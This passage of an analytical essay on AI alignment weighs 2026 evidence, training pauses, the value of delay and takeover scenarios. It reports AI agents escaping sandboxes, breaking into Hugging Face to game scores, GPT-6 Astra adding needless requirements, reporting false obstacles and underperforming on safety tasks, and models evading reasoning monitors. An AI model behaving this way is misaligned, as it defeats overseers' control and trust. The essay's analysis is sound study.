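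More recent figures come from a test in which Anthropic puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computer environment) and gives it tasks, most of which it can complete only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the share of more than 1,800 scenarios in which each model used files or login details from outside the sandbox.

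| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The same report says that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction a of the scenarios, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × rate when it does not recognise a test

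The measured rate is 3.1%. If Mythos 5.2 recognised half the scenarios as tests, the rate in the others would be 6.2%, and if it recognised nine in ten, the rate would be 31%. Test recognition could explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5 only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 92% of the scenarios, even if Mythos 5 had recognised none.

In a sandbox with obvious holes, 92% is plausible. But Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and did almost as well, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. This comparison is less convincing because models don't always mention their suspicions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that this earlier model could often tell a test from real use without saying so.

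Researchers can also try to make a model less aware that it is being tested. Before releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to recognise tests. The model then behaved better, whereas it should have behaved worse if awareness had been hiding bad behaviour. Leike concludes that awareness had some effect on Anthropic's results, but much less than real progress did. He was writing in January, before the most suspicious models came out. Anthropic says their suspicion makes it harder to predict how they will behave outside tests. The company also relies on monitoring during training, records of internal use, outside testers and studies of what happens inside the model.

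Models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and their attempts to work out how it was scored led them to break in. Audits that look like tests of a model's conduct may therefore miss misconduct that occurs when the model is trying to do well on a test of its abilities.

### Which findings should change anyone's mind

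Evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Suppose someone thinks the optimists and the pessimists are equally likely to be right. If the optimists gave a 90% chance that training would end the blackmail and the pessimists gave 60%, the result should raise that person's confidence in the optimists from 50% to 60%. If both groups had given 90%, that confidence should stay at 50%.

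Few people wrote down such predictions in advance. The table gives what each side's general argument would have led it to expect.

| Finding | Pessimists would expect | Optimists would expect | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better audit scores and no more blackmail | Visible faults disappear, partly because models recognise tests | Modest training really improves behaviour | Partly, in the optimists' favour for models near today's level |
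| Automated researchers reduce ten faults | Success where a computer can keep score | Success, and later success on harder work | Hardly |
| Hugging Face break-in | Models seek high scores by forbidden means, and companies miss warnings | Occasional failures that people can contain and learn from | Partly, in the pessimists' favour on training and warnings |
| Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor | Oversight weakens as models improve | A setback that developers can repair | Somewhat, in the pessimists' favour |
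| Risk rating rises to low | Risk grows with ability | Risk grows but stays small | Hardly |

The improvement in 2025 counts most against the fear that more reinforcement learning would quickly produce models that nobody could correct. Leike wrote his worried memo because he took that possibility seriously. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also found current models better aligned than he had expected. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Someone who already expected visible faults to be easy to fix, as Hubinger largely did, has much less reason to change their estimate.

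The break-in supports one of two fears that people often conflate. It supports the view that training produces agents that break rules for a score, and that copies of them can spread the habit to each other. It gives little support to the fear of an AI with lasting goals of its own, since the agents were pursuing marks on an exercise. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Those are large exceptions, and people disagree about whether they would persist in more capable agents, which the incident cannot settle.

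### Work that nobody can follow

No current study tests a system whose work people cannot understand. An audit needs a judge that can recognise bad behaviour, and the ten-fault study needed tests with known standards of success. At Hugging Face, investigators already struggled with the volume of material, but a person could still read a single message and see that an agent was planning to break in. If a superintelligence proposed a design for its successor, experts might study every line and still not know whether it was safe.

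This is a different problem from evaluation awareness. Better disguised tests might show how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested, but they would not help a judge who can see all of the work and still cannot tell whether it is good.

Researchers can approximate these conditions by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one, as Sonnet 5 did with the early version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 scored only two points lower on the Epoch index (156 to 158), and people had defined the faults it was looking for. A larger gap between the models would make the test harder and more informative, as long as people could still judge the outcome.

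Such tests will also take longer. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only when agents work for days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their five agents could make 150 attempts in two days because each attempt took about half an hour of training. If each attempt took three days, the same search would take three months.

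## Does unfinished safety work buy time, and what is extra time worth?

Safety research that falls short of a full solution can push back the deadline or help researchers get more done before it. A test can reveal a fault that leads a company to hold back a model. A demonstration of danger can persuade companies and governments to slow down. Methods for controlling imperfect AI can let people use it for safety research before they fully trust it. If developers agree to slow down together, tools that let them check on one another can help the agreement last.

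In 2026, the delays with a known length lasted days or weeks. In September, Amodei called for an extra year or two.

### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions to finish a task. Nobody can learn how to align a superintelligence from such tests, but the results were enough for OpenAI to cancel this release.

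On 17 November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it.

That delayed a product, but the deadline depends on what developers build, and a company can use an unreleased model to help make the next one. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people inside both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Stopping training would postpone the deadline, but keeping models internal might not. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

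Tests can buy more time if developers act on them during training. Anthropic has described a procedure in which researchers audit a model several times while building it. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the rough cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable. That explanation could be more valuable than the delay, because it would give other developers a reason to stop too.

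GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6.1, was not clearly better aligned than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two performed about equally well on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. The tests kept a worse model off the market, but the weeks gained did not visibly improve alignment.

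Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but is very worried that it was left to a private company. Unless the law prevents it, a company that voluntarily holds back a model can later decide to release it.

### What the incidents changed

Researchers stage demonstrations such as the blackmail experiment partly to persuade people who doubt the danger, but real incidents stopped training in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. That evidence counted for more because OpenAI had defined the level in advance.

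OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

The company stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also told Mills that it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a recent model so that it could improve security.

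| What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models after the September incident | 11 days |
| Release of a new Astra model planned for October | 17 to 47 days |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
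| Pre-training of a recent Anthropic model | Not disclosed |

OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, about 7% of a year. They probably delayed the world's most capable AI by less than that, because some work continued at OpenAI and other developers did not all stop at the same time.

A short pause can still be valuable if people know how they want to use it. OpenAI spent part of the September pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

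Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

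Permanent safeguards may cause more delay than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If computing were the only limit on research, ten months of work would now take twelve. The real effect is smaller, because the estimate does not cover all of the company's computing, but it lasts as long as the monitoring does. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that such requirements slow its releases.

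### Using AI before people fully trust it

Time is also worth more if researchers can do more safety work in it. If monitors and sandboxes can limit the damage a model does, researchers can use the model for safety work without first proving that its motives are good. When OpenAI moved its paused work to more secure systems in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. A pause managed this way lets safety work catch up a little.

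GPT-6 Astra revealed a problem with the approach. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model sometimes added unnecessary requirements to safety tasks, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. They then gave it matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capabilities work.

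If speed differed in the same proportion, safety work that should take 10 months would take 16. A company that gave equal numbers of agents to safety and capabilities would speed up capabilities more than safety, without anyone deciding to.

OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. He thought it might be treating some tasks as suspicious but avoiding an open refusal. When the researchers added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by 50%, which fits his explanation. The effect on research would be much the same whatever the reason. In most sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

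The fault had not appeared in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Soares said this kind of surprise shows that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models, and is a sign that it is time to back off. The fault does show that a new model can have new problems that existing monitors miss. But people noticed this one, designed a test for it and published the result while they could still act on it, which is how safety research on weaker AI is supposed to work.

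### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A company that slows down alone risks losing its position to one that does not. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* were both about the speed of the whole field. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it.

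Evaluators inside a company could check whether it had stopped a training run. But a shared slowdown would also need a measure that is comparable across companies. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests one based on log-perplexity, the prediction-error score that OpenAI has published for its models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main set of texts, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics once its models' scores fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

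He proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One condition might be finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Unfinished research would then buy time directly, because developers could not pass the limit until the research succeeded.

The measure is hard to compare between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 100 tokens and averages 0.70 per token, while another's divides it into 140 and averages 0.50. Both total 70, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second seems far past a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would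 solve this particular problem.

Companies also test their models on different texts, and letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its score, as Pachocki acknowledges in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while making its models more dangerous. Still, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers the measure much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

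Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. It was still a proposal in late November, and Exame reported on the 24th that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases. Amodei's extra year or two would require a far longer slowdown than either company had disclosed.

### What two more years would be worth

A simple model can show how the value of a delay depends on the kind of problem alignment is. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. Suppose researchers are equally likely to solve alignment in any month, and that doing so would take ten years on average. The chance that they finish within t years is

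P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10)

Two years would give them an 18% chance and four years a 33% chance. Extra time is worth most when they have little to begin with. Going from two years to four adds 15 percentage points, but going from 20 to 22 adds only about 2.5.

This version assumes that researchers could eventually find the answer without experimenting on a superintelligence. Suppose instead that the problem might take many equally likely forms, and that researchers could solve only a fifth of them without such experiments. The chance of success is then a fifth as large, however long they wait.

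| Time available | If no trials on superintelligence are needed | If only a fifth of the forms can be solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 years | 18% | 4% |
| 4 years | 33% | 7% |
| 10 years | 63% | 13% |
| 100 years | More than 99.9% | 20% |
| 300 years | More than 99.9% | 20% |

*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even 300 years might not be enough to align artificial superintelligence (ASI) if people can't try again after a failure. It says they would probably have little trouble if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. The last column helps to explain this view. In terms of the model, the dispute is about the ceiling on the chance of success, which more time does not raise.

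The example on the website comes from astronomy. Scholars held for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, and largely rejected Copernicus's alternative. Then Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. Soares and Yudkowsky expect alignment researchers to settle on a wrong theory in the same way, but this time the evidence against it would be a superintelligence killing everyone. A long delay might even make people more confident in the wrong theory.

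One reply is that Galileo did not have to go to Jupiter, because a better telescope let him collect the decisive evidence from a safe distance. If interpretability or experiments on weaker models can do the same for alignment, researchers could discover that a theory is wrong before they rely on it. That would raise the ceiling itself, but nobody knows how far, because we can't yet compare these methods' predictions about a superintelligence with how one behaves.

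Greenblatt (2025) is much more hopeful about what effort can achieve. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* ranks possible responses by how much political will they require, from Plan A, which requires the most, down to Plan E. The table shows how much time each of the first three plans would provide, and the simple model's result for that amount of time if no trials on superintelligence are needed.

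| Plan | What would have to happen | Time for safety work | Chance in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation and a slow, controlled advance | 10 years | 63% |
| B | The US government secures a lead for focused safety work | 1 to 3 years | 10–26% |
| C | A leading company spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 2–7% |

Under Plan D, a small team inside a company has little support and must decide how to use its limited computing power. Plan C already involves what Greenblatt calls a "janky" handoff of the work to AI, meaning a hasty, imperfect one.

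Greenblatt's estimate of a 7% existential risk assumes an effort like Plan A. The simple model leaves a 37% chance of not finishing in ten years, so the two disagree. One explanation is that a well-funded effort would do more each year. If k is the pace of the work compared with the original model, then

P(t) = 1 − exp(−k × t/10)

Reducing the chance of failure to 7% in ten years would require k to be about 2.7, which is plausible for a field that started small and could use AI for much of its research. Greenblatt's estimate could also be right if unfinished work were often good enough. The simple model counts everything short of a solution as failure, but partly effective safeguards can still reduce the risk.

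In the pessimistic version of the model, where people could solve only a fifth of the possible forms without trials, greater effort would not bring the chance of failure below 80%, even if k were 100. To accept Greenblatt's 7%, someone must believe either that evidence from weaker AI is almost always enough or that most failures to finish would not end in disaster. Someone who agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky has to reject both beliefs. For them, the best use of a delay is to prolong it or to find safe experiments that more closely resemble the decisive one.

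### What delay costs the living

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, any delay would mean deaths it might have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. He reverses Soares and Yudkowsky's warning, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). Bostrom concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

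About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year would save more of the people alive today than would die because of the delay, as long as it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. In the simple model, the first year of delay adds 9.5 points to the chance of solving alignment, or 1.9 in the pessimistic version. If failure meant extinction, both gains would exceed that threshold.

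How quickly waiting reduces the risk therefore matters more than how large the risk is. If the risk were 30% and waiting did not lower it, a delay would lead to deaths without preventing any. If it were 5% and a year of work would bring it down to 3%, waiting would be better. Bostrom's calculation is much more complex than this, because it also allows for how people value years of life at different times and of different quality. He finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off is a reason to move even faster.

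Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whose interests he counts. The paper considers people who already exist, and Bostrom says he set aside the question of what timing would be best for someone who mainly wants to minimise the risk of extinction. If people who might live in later centuries also count, the loss from a short delay looks small compared with the loss of all their lives. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström is one of the people the argument is meant to help, but he worries that an AI disaster will kill him before he reaches 65.

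### When delay backfires

A leading company can delay the first dangerous AI only by as much as its lead. If its closest rival is six months behind, a year's pause delays it by at most six months, and the rival then builds it first. The pause would do net harm if the rival were much less careful. This is why Greenblatt's Plan C would gain months, compared with years under Plan A.

Safety methods can also encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company will release a powerful system only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 15%. It would hold the system back at 20%, but if a new technique reduces the chance to 10%,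 it goes ahead, and humanity faces a 10% risk now that it would otherwise have put off. If the company would have released the system anyway, the technique would have halved the risk.

A test can have the same effect if people trust it too much. Suppose an audit delays one model in five by three months, which is an average delay of 0.6 months per model. If passing the audit makes the company confident enough to release the other four a month sooner, that brings releases forward by an average of 0.8 months, so the net effect of the audit is that models come out 0.2 months earlier on average. This becomes more likely as models get better at passing tests they should fail. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

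The longest-running dispute of this kind is about Christiano's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers wanted to make models do what people asked, but the method also made language models much more useful as products, and successful products bring in money for larger models. On the other hand, someone else might soon have found a similar method, and researchers needed helpful models to study many of today's alignment problems and to help with the research.

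In the simple model, a method that brings the deadline forward from ten years to nine breaks even if it makes safety work 11% faster. If it brings the deadline forward from three years to two, it has to make safety work 50% faster. A method that was worth publishing in 2017 could therefore be a bad trade now, even if it helped safety and capabilities work by the same amount as before.

### Pausing early or late

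A year of delay could be worth much more late in development, when researchers can study models much like the ones that worry them and get far better help from AI. If that help tripled the pace of safety work, the simple model would give a 26% chance of success in one year instead of 9.5%. In many of his scenarios, Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

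The risk of theft would also make a late pause harder to keep. Christiano told Patel that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can secure both their models and their research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence while AI was rapidly improving itself, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

Even a modest risk of theft adds up. If a held-back model had a 5% chance of being stolen each month, it would have a 46% chance of being stolen during a year's pause. A thief could use the model immediately, without repeating the work that went into it, so the theft might wipe out the whole delay.

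A late pause may also never begin. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is already about twice as fast as before, so the period in which AI is good enough to help but still weak enough to correct may be short. Companies could miss it while arguing about whether it had started. Bostrom himself warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

An early pause devoted to security could make a later one more useful. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September showed that a company can find and fix real weaknesses quickly when it stops to look for them. Much had remained to be found, since OpenAI's own agents had been able to reach the internet from systems the company had spent the summer strengthening.

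## What would a partial win look like?

People might avoid both extinction and AI takeover without ever finding a general solution to alignment. This partial win could happen if they made roughly human-level AI safe and put off building anything smarter, or if they relied on several imperfect safeguards that happened to cover each other's gaps. It could also happen if alignment turned out to be so easy that even careless developers got it right. A real partial win would probably involve some of each.

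### Stopping short of superintelligence

To show how limited a useful kind of alignment could be, Yudkowsky describes an AI told to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. Any AI that could do this would have technology far beyond ours, and it would have to complete the task without killing anyone. But its developers would not have to teach it what makes a human life go well. Building an AI that could safely work out what humanity would want on reflection, and then bring it about, would be much harder.

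MIRI based its plan on this difference. It hoped that someone would use an AI with strawberry-level alignment to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. Humanity could then take as long as it needed to decide what to do with superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected that, even if things went well, it would take between three months and two years for powerful enough AI to spread beyond the first few developers. One of them would have to act before then.

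A partial win that depends on limiting AI development would last only as long as the limit did. If one actor enforced the limit by stopping all the others, it would hold something close to the power of a world government, which creates dangers of its own. An agreement between governments would be less drastic, but they would have to keep enforcing it as chips improved and training became cheaper.

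### Safeguards with holes

Karnofsky argues that safety measures could be bad and still be enough, just as a bed net full of holes can still keep someone from catching malaria. He expects society to handle AI the way it handles most things, with rules that companies can game, imperfect security and reckless people even in the best laboratories. He says many successful human efforts look like this up close, including the eradication of smallpox.

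Suppose three safeguards each stop 80% of an AI's attempts to do something catastrophic, and they fail independently. Together they stop 99.2% of attempts, but if the AI tried 100 times, the chance of stopping every attempt would be only 45%. If developers shut the AI down after its first attempt, it would have a 1 in 125 chance of succeeding. Imperfect safeguards therefore depend on people reacting at once, but OpenAI's staff missed several early signs of the attack on Hugging Face.

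Developers could also give a model less reason to try to break out. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points to signs that some models want high scores for their own sake, and high scores would be easy to provide. The developer could promise such a model a high score for as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously. The model would then have little to gain from breaking out and would risk losing the score. The proposal would not work on a model that wanted more than any developer could give, and it could backfire if it made the model less useful or more ambitious.

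### How luck might be enough

In 2023, Karnofsky described "success without dignity", a future in which humanity prepares badly for AI and survives anyway. He put the chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10% even if the research fields and communities concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grew and produced no surprising insights.

Karnofsky's story begins with AI of about human level. Developers train a model to predict human writing and then reward it for work that people approve of. He thought the result would probably be dangerous by default, but that alignment at this level could plausibly be easy. He named several factors that would decide between the two, and the table compares the lucky answer for each with the evidence since.

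| What decides it | Lucky answer | Evidence since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can score better by deceiving its supervisors | Rarely | Often enough that training has reinforced complex cheating |
| How the model applies its training to new situations | It does what its supervisors hope for, in the ordinary sense | Mixed: Hacker Opus cheated on many tests but otherwise behaved normally |
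| What people reward | Each step, after checking it | More and more, the final outcome |
| Whether high ability brings ambitious goals | It does not | No clear sign of lasting goals in the models people have studied |

The assumption about what people reward has proved least accurate. In 2023, the most capable models were trained mostly on text, with very little reinforcement learning, and developers found it awkward to train models on the outcomes of long tasks. For this reason, Karnofsky thought the shortest path from there to transformative AI looked fairly favourable. He also correctly guessed that developers would come to rely more on outcomes. They have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so the most favourable version of his story no longer describes how companies build AI.

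Karnofsky's proposed countermeasures have held up better. He suggested training AI systems to argue that other systems are dangerous. People would investigate a random sample of the arguments so that only sound ones were rewarded. Developers could also search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train the behaviour away, or train a model on its internal states, for instance by penalising signs of dishonesty. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, which reduced lying without teaching the model to evade it, is an early success for that last idea. Karnofsky expected all of these methods to weaken as AI improved, because people would find it harder to judge the arguments and models would learn to recognise tests and disguise their thinking.

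One company's safe AI does not stop another company from building unsafe AI. In Karnofsky's story, making human-level AI safe takes few resources, so most developers do it and safe systems soon greatly outnumber unsafe ones. The safe systems then do research, monitor other AI and repair security holes. They might find an alignment method that also works on stronger AI, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring. They might also make computers secure enough to contain even very capable AI. Safety research would not have to keep pace with AI's abilities for long, because one of these results could be enough.

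Karnofsky's story needs systems that would raise the alarm, but some of the agents at Hugging Face that judged the attack unethical simply left. Companies also run thousands of copies of the same model, so one hidden fault could make most of the safe systems unsafe at the same time.

### Karnofsky's objections to his own story

One of the three objections Karnofsky took seriously was that AI might go from human level to far beyond it before safe systems could do much work. He thought this jump could take as little as a few months, and that much would depend on whether AI research produced more AI workers or smarter ones. More workers at the same level would be easier to keep safe, but he guessed that smarter ones were more likely.

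It might also be very hard to build even human-level AI without giving it ambitious goals of its own, as Soares argued in a long exchange with Karnofsky. Finally, attack might be so much easier than defence that a few rogue systems could cause a catastrophe despite being heavily outnumbered. Karnofsky replied that capable people who want to cause mass destruction do appear from time to time, but have not managed it on that scale without a government or large following behind them.

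Karnofsky thought each of the three objections was plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. Suppose each has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, and any one of them would be enough to make the story fail. The chance that all three are wrong is then 22%. That is consistent with his claim of more than 10%, but failure is still much more likely than success. Karnofsky told his readers not to relax, because he wanted to show that extra effort could make a difference.

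### Would partly aligned AI make a partly good future?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't see alignment as all-or-nothing, but they think partial alignment would probably still be catastrophic. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the inference that if an AI shared most human values, most of the future would likely go well. They accept that someone who understood AI well enough could design it to tolerate errors, but deny that a model tolerates errors just because it behaves well 95% of the time.

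An AI designed to tolerate mistakes might try to do what people mean and let them correct it when they find an error. Some of its initial values could then be wrong without causing disaster, just as an engineer who understands the loads on a bridge can build in enough strength to make up for mistakes in her calculations. Someone who has only watched cars cross the bridge safely doesn't know how much spare strength it has, or whether a lorry would bring it down. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI is possible in principle, but they consider it a pipe dream with today's methods, and they expect the willingness to accept correction to be hard to preserve as AI becomes more capable.

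*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* imagines an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. It might identify the best possible day and make everyone repeat it forever. The answer treats this outcome as unlikely, since anyone skilled enough to give an AI nearly all human values could probably give it the rest. But such an AI would differ from one that has all human values and gives them little weight. An AI that gave the full set a weight of 5% might leave people a small but pleasant corner of the universe, while an AI with only 95% of the values might arrange the whole universe in a way nobody could bear.

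Carlsmith accepts this worry about AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, where even small flaws in its motives could be a problem. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that people do not need to build such systems. He focuses mainly on AI of intermediate ability, which could help make later AI safe. This AI needs to follow instructions in situations where it could do great harm, and he thinks it could do so even if its motives were alien.

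This is a good answer for a partial win that stops at about human level, because people would still decide what the future should contain. It does not justify a plan to give superintelligence lasting control and hope that its values are close enough.

### AI that cares a little

AI might also take over but spare people. In 2023, Christiano and Soares argued online about how likely that is. Christiano estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its potential resources by killing everyone. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay, because very fast industrial growth would wreck the human habitat. Keeping Earth livable might slow that growth by about a month.

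A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than that on causes such as protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought people would give at least a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures, so an AI a million times less kind would still give a trillionth, which would be enough to spare humanity. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI would be even less kind than that, since developers train it on human writing and reward it for being kind.

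Soares replied that the way an AI cares about people matters more than how much it cares. An AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes, but only the most careful people might survive getting what they asked for. An AI that met a baby would have to decide whether satisfying the baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up. Soares guessed that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it friendship instead of giving it whatever it wanted. An AI might likewise improve people until they were unrecognisable. He conceded that if an AI cared in precisely the right way, people alive today might well have an enjoyable future, and he was not sure he was more than 90% confident that such outcomes wouldn't happen.

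In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would need a reason to spare Earth, even if doing so took very little of its energy. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collected by about 4.5 ten-billionths. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Yudkowsky observes that Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. Christiano argues that AI could easily have a reason to spare Earth.

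In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without consent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
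| Industrial growth makes Earth uninhabitable | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AI wants people dead or altered beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| Killing people helps AI to win or keep power | About 25% of people on average, if growth has not caused extinction | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll across all cases is roughly half of humanity.

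The figure for industrial growth depends on whether AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that it would, perhaps because it cares about them itself or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because several AI systems were racing each other and none could risk waiting. Together these figures give about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

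A commenter doubted that slight caring works this way. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples always buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer one more galaxy to either. Greenblatt answered that he means an AI that cares enough to give up a little when it has to choose. He thinks even people who care mostly about total happiness would refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This is true of people, but the dispute is about whether it would be true of AI. Another reader put the expected share of deaths after a takeover at 89%.

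Greenblatt doesn't think raising expected deaths from 25% to 90% should change what people do much, because takeover would be terrible either way. A takeover that people survive is still not a partial win, because they would have permanently lost the power to stop the AI or choose a different future. Yudkowsky and Soares compare life under such an AI to living in a terrarium, and call the loss of the rest of the universe a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

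Many people would still much prefer a partial win to extinction. During the 2023 argument, another participant said that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspected that they would change their minds on reflection. But someone can think losing the galaxies would be a tragedy and still care enormously whether billions of people live.

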